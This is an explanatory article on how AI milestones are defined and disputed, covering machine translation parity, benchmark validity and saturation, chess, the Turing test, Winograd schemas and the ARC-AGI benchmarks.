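# Moving Goalposts in AI Milestones, and the Example of Self-Driving Cars

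## What an AI milestone consists of, and what it means to move one

An AI milestone is a stated achievement that people treat as a sign that artificial intelligence has reached a certain point. Beating the world chess champion was one. Another is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Chess then quickly lost much of its standing as a measure of thinking, and the GPT-4.5 result barely made the news. Critics call this moving the goalposts, which means changing the criterion for success after a machine has met it or when it is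 about to. There is a similar dispute over self-driving cars. Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but people in remote centres help them, and observers disagree about whether that counts as autonomy.

Money and legal duties can depend on whether an AI milestone has been reached. Scientific American reports that the October 2025 version of Microsoft's contract with OpenAI lets Microsoft keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability), and that an expert panel must verify the declaration. Laws, forecasts and the safety commitments of AI companies also refer to milestones.

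### The five parts

An AI milestone can be divided into five parts. The *concept* is the ability that the achievement should demonstrate. Most concepts are too vague to check directly, so an *operational test* stands in for them, which is a definite procedure that somebody can carry out. The *threshold* is the score or condition at which the milestone counts as reached. The *conditions* are the circumstances of the test, such as time, tools and what human help the machine may have, which is often the most disputed. The *judge* is the person, panel or program that decides whether the result meets the threshold.

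In an invented example, a firm claims that its program translates German into English as well as a professional. The firm picks 500 newspaper sentences and has both the program and a professional translator translate them. It recruits bilingual crowd workers online to score each translation from 0 to 100 without knowing where it came from. The program averages 86 and the translator 85, so the firm announces that it has reached the milestone. In the table, one part of the trial changes at a time.

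| Part | The firm's trial | The change | Verdict after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Translating news as well as a professional | Translating contracts as well as a professional | Open, since the trial included no contracts |
| Operational test | 500 separate sentences | 50 whole articles | Program 80, translator 86: not reached |
| Threshold | An average at least equal to the translator's | No more seriously wrong sentences than the translator's | Program 15, translator 5: not reached |
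| Conditions | An editor may repair 25 of the program's sentences | No repairs by people | Program 83, translator 85: not reached |
| Judge | Bilingual crowd workers | Professional translators | Program 78, translator 88: not reached |

All five changes put the program at a disadvantage, but the opposite changes would help it. For example, a firm whose program had failed on whole articles could rerun the trial on single sentences and announce a success.

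### The same changes in a real case

Researchers have made several of these changes to a real claim. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between ratings of the machine's output and ratings of a professional translation, and they had bilingual crowd workers rate the sentences one by one. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) had other people rate the same machine output under different designs.

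The result depended on whether raters compared sentences or whole articles. When professional translators compared isolated sentences for accuracy, they preferred the machine's version 49.5% of the time and the human's 41.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the machine's version 37.0% of the time and the human's 52.0%, which was a significant difference. One article, about a festival in Hong Kong, shows why. The machine called it the "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only the second sentence has little reason to suspect that the name is wrong.

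The origin of the text also mattered. Half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test set had been translated from English, and translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose. Läubli and colleagues found no significant difference in how raters judged the machine and human translations of those sentences, but the raters clearly preferred the human translations of sentences originally written in Chinese.

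Two professional translators ranked the human version significantly above the machine's, but three language-technology researchers did not. This is good evidence that changing the judge can change the verdict on the same machine output. Both groups were small and rated a 2018 system in one language direction, so the figures are poor evidence about machine translation today.

A weakness of Microsoft's threshold is that "no significant difference" is easier to achieve in a small trial than in a large one, because a small trial can detect only large differences. If Läubli and colleagues had collected half as many ratings of whole articles and obtained the same percentages, the human lead would no longer have been significant, and the machine would technically have passed.

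The clearest evidence that the conditions matter comes from *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,456 passages that leading systems translate badly and gave each at least one rule that a correct translation must satisfy. One passage is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The leading systems translated it into Czech with a feminine word for "nurse", which the rule forbids. Language models passed 7.2% of the examples on average when they saw only the text, and 89.8% when they also saw the human-written rules. With rules they had written themselves, they passed only 12.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from a person pointing out where the difficulty lay. Whether 7.2% or 89.8% is the right measure of the models depends on whether a user would supply such a hint, and somebody has to decide that before interpreting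 the scores.

The same benchmark shows even more clearly how much the result depends on the judge. All six AI models that Zouhar and colleagues used as general-purpose judges scored the translations of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro above the human ones. Human annotators ranked the human translations highest, as did AI models that only had to check the specific rules. Those models passed Gemini on between 37% and 44% of the examples, depending on which model did the checking. Human judges aren't a fixed standard either, because they differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026).

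The concept behind a milestone can also be interpreted in different ways. Whether a machine translates "as well as a human" depends on which humans are meant. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) quotes a 2016 claim about "average bilingual" translators alongside Microsoft's claim about professionals. The answer also depends on the kind of text. WMT (2025), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, described general translation between widely used languages as of nearly human quality, but the translation of scientific, financial and legal texts as far from solved. For a small language, ordinary ratings can show a gap between machine and human translation. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), evaluators of medical texts in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, gave high marks to an AI model's translations but significantly higher ones to human translations. People may agree on all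 these results and still disagree about whether machines translate as well as professionals.

### Benchmarks, proxies and construct validity

Many AI milestones rest on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A benchmark is a *proxy* for something people care about but cannot measure. *Construct validity* is how well the score supports claims about that thing. The idea comes from psychology, where a "construct" is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as a personality trait. One way to check construct validity is to compare tests with each other, a method that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Several tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should give similar rankings, and they should agree with each other more closely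 than with tests of something else.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break benchmarks down in much the same way as the five parts above: researchers turn a phenomenon into a task, score the task with a metric, and base a claim on the score. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the metric is exact match with the correct final answer. They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but have more reservations about using its scores to measure logical reasoning in general. They also note that models did markedly worse on fresh questions of the same type, probably because the original questions had leaked into the models' training data.

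GSM8K is one of the better cases. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. If a test's makers never argued that it captures the concept, a critic who rejects a pass may be raising an objection that was just as valid when the test appeared, though it would have been more convincing if raised then.

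### Saturation

A benchmark can also stop being useful through *saturation*, when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss of separation with an index $S = e^{-R^2}$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. $S$ approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty.

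Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions. The study's method treats them as only 100, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%, the uncertainty is about 4 points, $R$ is about 0.5 and $S$ is about 0.78, which the study classes as high. If the fifth-best model scores 80% instead, $S$ falls to about 0.002. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index $S$ of 0.7 or more.

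Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index would also be high if five models all scored around 30%. They call this stagnation, and it does not mean that anyone has solved the task. Real saturation may mean the task has been solved, provided the test was valid. Saturation also differs from reaching human level, since models can pass the human score on a benchmark and still differ measurably from one another. Saturation is therefore a good reason to want a new benchmark, but not to withdraw credit for the old result.

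### The charge of moving the goalposts

People usually use the phrase "moving the goalposts" loosely. To make the accusation precise, an accuser has to establish who set the criterion and when, whether the same person or body later changed it, and whether the change came after a system had met the criterion or was plainly about to. If any of these elements is missing, the complaint may still have merit, but it is not strictly about moving the goalposts.

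In a Scientific American article, a friend of the writer argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, and that the goalposts shift each time AI improves. He may well be right about 1995. But he is describing the general public over thirty years, and most of those people never committed to any criterion. General opinion has drifted, but it is hard to show that any particular person moved the goalposts.

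Two cases from machine translation come closer to moving the goalposts. Läubli and colleagues applied a stricter standard after Microsoft had announced its success, but Microsoft had set the original one, so they were disputing someone else's standard. The organisers of WMT changed their own rules after a success. In 2018 a system for translating English into Czech beat the human translation under their evaluation rules. In 2019 they began to show raters the surrounding document and to use only texts originally written in the source language, and the human translation came out significantly better than the same system. However, Läubli and colleagues also record that the organisers, when they reported the 2018 result, warned against reading it as parity with humans and said that their evaluation would need updating, so they had never offered the old rules as a criterion for parity.

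The change can take four forms. One is *raising the bar*, which means demanding more on the same test. A higher threshold does this, but so do stricter conditions or a harsher judge, even if the threshold stays the same. For example, if the invented firm's critics insist on professional translators as raters, "at least equal to the translator" becomes harder to meet although its wording hasn't changed.

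*Lowering the bar* gets less attention, perhaps because the people who do it are usually announcing good news. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, remarked that some people now want to set the bar for AGI so high that most humans would fail it, and took this as a sign of progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's claims, replied in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that Legg's side had lowered the bar, like a basketball rim dropped "from 10 feet to 7". He argued that people are bad at multiplying long numbers, yet nobody would buy a calculator that was only better than the average person. Their disagreement over who moved the bar, and in which direction, cannot be settled without an earlier text that specified where it was.

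*Replacing the test* keeps the concept and changes the procedure. Translation researchers have done this openly. WMT (2025) noted that general test sets sometimes fail to tell machine output from human translation, and called for more targeted ones. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the harder main test that WMT's organisers built that year. Low scores on a replacement test can result from how its passages were chosen. The Last Translation Benchmark admits a passage only if at least eight of ten systems fail on it and the contributor's own translation passes, so low machine scores and high human scores are built in. Zouhar and colleagues say they do not mean to estimate the quality that a typical user gets. Their results show that machines still make mistakes that people can avoid, but cannot show that an earlier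 pass on ordinary news was mistaken.

Finally, someone can *reinterpret a pass* by keeping the test, the threshold and the score but denying that they show what people had thought. People did this with chess after 1997, and when they do it with one task after another, it is called the AI effect. Reinterpretation is the hardest of the four to check, because nobody has to publish a revised rule. The best evidence is whatever the person wrote, before the machine passed, about what a pass would show.

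## Achievements that stopped counting as intelligence

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Around 1970, Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on user interfaces, expressed the idea as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". That is the wording he gives in the CV on his website, though people usually quote him as saying that artificial intelligence is "whatever hasn't been done yet". He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so when a machine or an animal shows some ability, they conclude that the ability can't be intelligence.

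The misquotation is about which programs count as AI, while Tesler was talking about what counts as intelligence. People can stop calling a program AI without deciding that it is less intelligent than they had thought. For example, McCorduck (2004) noted in *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field, that credit-card companies had used AI for more than two decades to spot unusual transactions. Most of their customers probably never thought of it as AI.

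Several well-known statements of the AI effect are about what gets called AI. Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the AI programs that work, leaving AI researchers with the problems they haven't solved. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, complained that "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", a remark that Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) dates to the 1970s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks came closer to Tesler's point in 2002, when he observed that people who understand how a system works often regard it as "just computation". But Brooks suggested that this happens because people have learned how the machine works, whereas Tesler had in mind people protecting the special status of humans.

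These are all remarks by people close to the field, not measurements. Checking them requires comparing what particular people expected of a test with what they said after a machine passed it.

### Chess and Go

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which also cites Tesler's theorem, that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Any program that good would be one "of general intelligence", and it might well say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He presented this as a personal opinion that could change as AI developed.

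When Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, it simulated millions of possible plays every second and picked the one with the best outcome, according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute. The magazine compares this brute-force method to guessing a neighbour's four-digit bank code by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on, where a person might start with the neighbour's year of birth.

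Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had already described Deep Blue's limits in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov had won an earlier match against it. Davis pointed out that the program could only produce an excellent next move, and that it had no concept of strategy and could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" He considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved. He recalled that it had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he allowed that hindsight might be affecting his memory.

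Hofstadter had in effect claimed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Once Deep Blue had won, he had to either call it generally intelligent or give up the claim. Deep Blue clearly could not discuss chess, let alone poetry, so giving up the claim was the reasonable choice. He changed his mind about what chess shows, but it would be unfair to call this an evasion.

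Hofstadter later raised a different objection. In a profile by James Somers, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he granted that Deep Blue played very good chess but asked "so what?", since it did not explain how people play chess or how Kasparov understands a chessboard. A program could fail this standard however well it played, and the 1979 prediction did not mention it. But Somers reports that Hofstadter had distanced himself from mainstream AI almost as soon as he joined it, so he probably didn't invent the standard to deal with Deep Blue. McCarthy, who had complained that working AI loses its name, also thought that the success of computer chess had taught the field too little. In a 1997 review in *Science*, he compared computer chess to a version of genetics in which researchers had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

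Davis's review shows how a critic can protect a view against either result. He took Kasparov's victory as evidence for Hofstadter's deeper theme that a reasoner must be able to step outside a problem and think about it abstractly, as Kasparov had done to find Deep Blue's weaknesses. But Davis added that the point would stand even if a later program beat every human player. If a human win supports the view, a human loss should count against it at least a little. In Davis's favour, he said this before the loss rather than inventing it afterwards.

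The same thing then happened with Go, a board game more complex than chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the world's best players between 2015 and 2017. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) credits AlphaGo with new combinations of self-play and reinforcement learning (learning from the results of its own games) that greatly influenced later research. The objection that Deep Blue relied on brute force therefore applies less easily to AlphaGo. The paper still groups Go with checkers and chess as difficult problems that nobody believed were essential to building an intelligent agent, since most people play these games badly without being any less intelligent.

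This argument has two problems. It shows that a mind can be intelligent without being good at Go, but the claim behind a milestone is the converse, that anything good at the game is intelligent. Also, at least one prominent person, Hofstadter, did believe that beating everyone at chess would take general intelligence. Davis, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, had quoted the passage where Hofstadter said this.

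### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in 1950 because, he argued, people who cannot distinguish a machine from a human in conversation have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

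The first robust evidence of a machine passing the test came 75 years later. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. An interrogator exchanged text messages with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine. After at most five minutes, the interrogator decided which was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 such games, with a median length of eight messages.

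The researchers gave two of the language models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, either a minimal prompt or a "persona" prompt. In the minimal prompt, they told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. For comparison, they also tested an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

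| Machine | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. This has the same weakness as Microsoft's threshold for translation, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. They included ELIZA partly to check for this problem, and the interrogators did distinguish it from a human significantly more often than chance. GPT-4.5's pass doesn't depend on this weakness, because with the persona it beat the real humans significantly more than half the time in both groups. LLaMa's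 pass is less certain. It won 45% of 108 games against the students, and at the same win rate, four times as many games would probably have put it significantly below 50%.

The 30% figure in Turing's forecast would make a poor pass mark. ELIZA nearly reached it, winning 27% of its games among the Prolific workers. In 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges at a contest, and the organiser announced a pass. Kocijan and colleagues call Goostman "clearly non-intelligent". Critics who rejected Goostman weren't abandoning a standard Turing had set, because he offered the number as a prediction and never said that a machine reaching it should count as intelligent.

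Most objections to the 2025 pass were first raised decades earlier, though they may still be right or wrong. Jones and Bergen trace the complaint that human judges are too easily fooled to Gunderson in 1964 and to Hayes and Ford in 1995. Other critics found the test too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the human only has to be honest. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that no single test of intelligence could be decisive.

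The transcripts support the view that the test measures something other than intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human, so the persona prompt included an instruction not to pretend to have broad knowledge. A machine can therefore do better on this test by hiding what it can do, which is odd for a test of intelligence. Jones and Bergen conclude that it is fundamentally a test of humanlikeness.

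"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" argues that GPT-4.5 could not have won through superficial tricks of style alone, because in every game it had to seem more human than the real person it was up against. This seems too strong. Interrogators gave linguistic style as the reason for their choices more often than anything else, and the persona prompt, which mostly concerned style and personality, raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. A trick of style could well decide a direct comparison between two strangers after about eight messages.

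It is also open to dispute whether the model or the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen call this a distinction without a difference, since ELIZA's performance was also the work of its programmers, and a developer could train the persona into a model permanently. Their argument is good if the question is whether machines can pass as human, but the 36% result is better evidence of how GPT-4.5 behaves without the persona.

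Scientific American treats the muted reaction to the result as a sign that people have changed their definition of intelligence. The writer Brian Christian had predicted in 2011 that the first year in which computers passed the Turing test would be "a historic, epochal one", and for most people it plainly wasn't. But a lack of headlines is weak evidence of changed definitions, because the result may have told people little that was new. Jones and Bergen had already reported a 54% success rate for GPT-4 in an easier version of the test, where the interrogator talks to a single witness, and millions of people had been talking to chatbots for more than two years.

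### Winograd schemas

Researchers dissatisfied with the Turing test were looking for something better long before 2025. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge around 2010. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators.

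A machine taking the test sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to say what the pronoun refers to. The pairing defeats many shortcuts. For instance, a program that always picks the nearest noun will be right about one sentence of a pair and wrong about the other, so it will score about 50%. The rules also exclude pairs that simple word association could solve. In one such pair, a racecar zooms past a school bus because it was going so "fast" or so "slow", which a program could solve because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. People should score close to 100%. Levesque argued that the challenge would be a better test of understanding than Turing's because it was trivial to mark and difficult to game.

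At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. The first better-than-chance score on the original examples, 57.1%, came in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his co-workers reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November. The successful method was to take a language model trained on a very large amount of text and train it further on problems of the same kind.

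Kocijan's co-authors in 2022 included Davis, who had written most of the schemas, and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with him and Levesque. They judged that the challenge was easy for humans and easy to mark, as intended, but had failed as a test of common sense. They recalled believing that a solution would lead to artificial agents capable of things only humans could do, and they called the challenge's defeat "sobering". Their main mistake, they wrote, was to assume that because people seem to use common sense to interpret pronouns, a machine would have to use it too.

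Several researchers had warned the challenge's makers. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. Two months later Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, which is roughly what happened. At a conference in 2012 another researcher asked the makers whether they would really be convinced that a system was intelligent if it passed. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested requiring each system to explain its answers, but the makers left this out because they had no clear way to mark the explanations. Kocijan and colleagues report all of this and say the critics were right.

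Of the cases here, this one best fits the charge of moving the goalposts, because the people who set the test also reinterpreted the pass, though they were unusually open about it. They show that high scores are weak evidence of common sense, since a system specially trained for one kind of question may be unable to use the same knowledge elsewhere. Their argument that the systems lacked common sense is weaker. They mostly say there was little evidence that the systems had it, and they were judging models from about 2019 to 2022.

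### One group changing its mind, or different critics

Hofstadter trusted chess as a sign of general intelligence in 1979 and later gave it up, but he never trusted Winograd schemas. Davis, if his memory is right, never trusted chess, but he trusted Winograd schemas and later gave them up. Each man changed his mind about only one test, but an observer who lumped them together as "the experts" would see a group that embraced each test in turn and dropped it as soon as a machine passed.

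A change in who is speaking could explain much of the apparent AI effect. Before a machine passes a test, most of the discussion comes from people who believe in the test, because they are proposing it and working on it. Afterwards, journalists ask what the result means and long-standing sceptics have plenty to say, so opinion seems to have shifted even if nobody has changed their mind.

Asking the same people twice would give better evidence. Suppose that in 1995 a magazine had asked 100 experts whether a win over the world chess champion would show intelligence, and 60 had said yes. If it had asked a different 100 in 1998 and only 30 had said yes, the experts might have changed their minds, or the magazine might just have picked more sceptical ones. Asking the same 100 both times would settle that. The magazine would also need to ask about something that no machine had done in the meantime,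 such as writing a good novel. If the experts had grown just as sceptical about novels, then Deep Blue's victory would not be the explanation.

Such a survey could also distinguish Tesler's explanation from Brooks's. The researchers could tell half of the participants only that a machine had passed some test, and tell the other half both that it had passed and how. If people valued the test less after learning only that a machine had passed, that would support Tesler's view that people are guarding human uniqueness. If they valued it less only after learning how the machine had passed, they would be responding to information about the method, as they reasonably might with Deep Blue.

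Some evidence even suggests the opposite, that people grant machines more than they used to. McCorduck (2001), in *What Questions Have Disappeared?*, recalled that the question "Can machines think?" was hotly debated through the 1960s, 1970s and even 1980s, until the answer became "Of course". She thought the dispute had been about the social definition of thinking, and that a generation of intellectuals who took their identity from their intelligence had grown too old to press the question. Turing had predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. McCorduck's account is also just one observer's impression, and she was sympathetic to AI, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public withdraws the word "thinking" every time a machine succeeds.

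In her 2004 account of arithmetic, she observed that machines had been "smarter" than people at it for more than a century, and that nobody felt threatened by this any more. But people can stop feeling threatened without changing their definition of intelligence. They can get used to a calculator and still agree that a child who multiplies large numbers in her head is showing intelligence, since the child and the calculator may do it in different ways.

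Even if each critic is consistent, critics can still go wrong collectively by explaining away each result separately and missing the combined weight of the evidence. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the systems that beat the Winograd schemas were separate machines, each built or specially trained for its task, so it was fair to dismiss each as narrow. That objection is weaker when one system passes many different tests. Suppose each pass is twice as likely from a generally capable system as from a narrow one, and the passes are independent. Five passes by the same system then multiply the odds that it is generally capable by $2^5 = 32$, although each alone would only double them. Real tests overlap, so the true factor would be smaller.

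### Crediting machines too readily

People also make the opposite mistake of attributing understanding or feelings to a simple program because of how it talks. This tendency is called the ELIZA effect, after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, and many early users were reportedly convinced that it understood them, even though Weizenbaum explained its limitations.

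Weizenbaum was suspicious of such impressions before he built ELIZA. In 1961 he had written a program that could beat people at five-in-a-row, and the players' reactions led him to propose a sardonic measure of success in AI, the percentage of observers a program fools multiplied by how long they take to catch on. Hiding a program's workings better can raise its score on that measure without making it more intelligent.

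If people tend to give new programs too much credit, some of what looks like the AI effect is the correction of an earlier mistake. A critic's essay in The American Scholar argues that people often credit new software as AI when it comes from an institution with "AI" in its title, then later demote it to ordinary software. Tesler and McCarthy noticed the same demotions but thought them unfair. Which account fits a given case depends on whether the original credit was deserved. In Hofstadter's chess prediction it wasn't, because he credited a future chess champion with abilities that Deep Blue turned out not to need.

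Jones and Bergen's experiment shows how hard it is to measure the ELIZA effect. Many of the interrogators who chose ELIZA did so because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA's 23% win rate is therefore not proof that nearly a quarter of judgments were gullible. By 2025 people had got used to polite and helpful chatbots, which may be why ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable program.

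Judges can also mistake real people for machines. At the 2003 Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, at least one judge ranked each of the two hidden human participants as a machine.

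## How benchmarks are replaced, corrected and rescored

When the makers of a benchmark change its rules, they usually publish the changes. This makes it easier to see which part of a milestone has moved than it was with chess and the Turing test, where opinion shifted without any change to the rules. Benchmark makers may *replace* a benchmark with a harder one, *correct* faulty tasks in it, or *rescore* a system by testing or marking it on the same tasks under different rules. All three kinds of change happened to prominent benchmarks in 2026, and some scores moved by tens of points although the model was the same.

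### Replacement: the ARC-AGI series

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how far the new situations differ from the ones it practised on. For example, if two systems start with the same knowledge and spend an hour on the same unfamiliar games, the one that plays better afterwards is more intelligent by this definition.

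Chollet used this idea to answer people who complain about the AI effect. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. The inference fails for a chess program because its skill may come from its programmers' intelligence. In his view, a task can demonstrate intelligence only if it consists of learning a broad range of new tasks.

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1) as an attempt at such a test. Each puzzle contains about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with three attempts to get every cell right. In one puzzle, a diagonal line must continue across the grid and rebound when it meets a red obstacle. The puzzles use no language and assume only basic notions of objects,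 numbers, geometry and goals, which Chollet thought people are more or less born with. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

Progress was slow for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that a 2024 competition raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%. Shortly afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did remarkably well, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) concluded that the field needed a harder version of the test. By the end of 2025, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were scoring above 90% on the original puzzles, according to Push to Talk.

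The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It kept the grids, but its puzzles require several steps of reasoning and take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things out.

The third version also measures efficiency directly. If a typical successful human needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a cap. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%. Each level is weighted by its number, so a model that plays the first three of five levels as efficiently as a human and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/15 = 40\%$ for the game.

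| Version | Released | What the solver has to do | An early score | A later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 20% (competition winner, 2020) | Above 90% (several models, end of 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Infer and combine several rules | About 3% (o3, April 2025) | 54% (a system built on Gemini 3 Pro, 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Discover the rules and aim of a game by playing it | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, at release) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

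The table shows the overall trend, not exact gains, because it mixes competition entries with commercial models that had far more computing power. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports 24% for the 2025 competition winner and 54% for a commercial system that cost $30 per puzzle.

Only the operational test changed between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 also changed the concept, by requiring systems to explore and choose goals as well as infer rules. The threshold changed too, from the 85% score required for the foundation's grand prize in 2024 and 2025 to matching human efficiency across all the private games. A model can therefore solve 90% of the old puzzles and almost none of the new games without having lost any ability.

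Besides high scores, the foundation had another reason for a new test. It believes that companies had, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles, which Chollet had wanted to prevent. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites a reasoning transcript from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC, but the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC puzzles, many of which have been public since 2019, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that training.

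*PotARCin* (2026) still uses the old version, ARC-AGI-1, to investigate whether a model that draws the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that the series might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Harder puzzles of the same class would not remove that worry, but the switch to games partly addresses it.

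### What ARC's makers said a high score would show

In 2019 Chollet suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally require human-like reasoning. He called this "highly speculative" and compared it to AI pioneer Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would bring broader abilities. He also warned that ARC might have unintelligent shortcuts he had not foreseen.

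Later statements were bolder. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, a web page from the benchmark's 2025 preview, introduced the game benchmark as the first evaluation to measure "human-like intelligence in AI". It also said that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" once an artificial system learns as efficiently as humans do. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* likewise states that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human". Neither page says that a high score would be enough to declare AGI, but a reader who combined the preview page's two claims could easily expect that.

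Other statements were more careful. In an interview with Push to Talk, the ARC team claimed only that an unsolved benchmark is good evidence that AGI has not arrived. This doesn't imply that solving the benchmark would show that AGI has arrived, just as passing a driving theory test doesn't show that someone is ready to drive, even though failing it shows that they aren't. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also describes the gap between current AI and AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the test.

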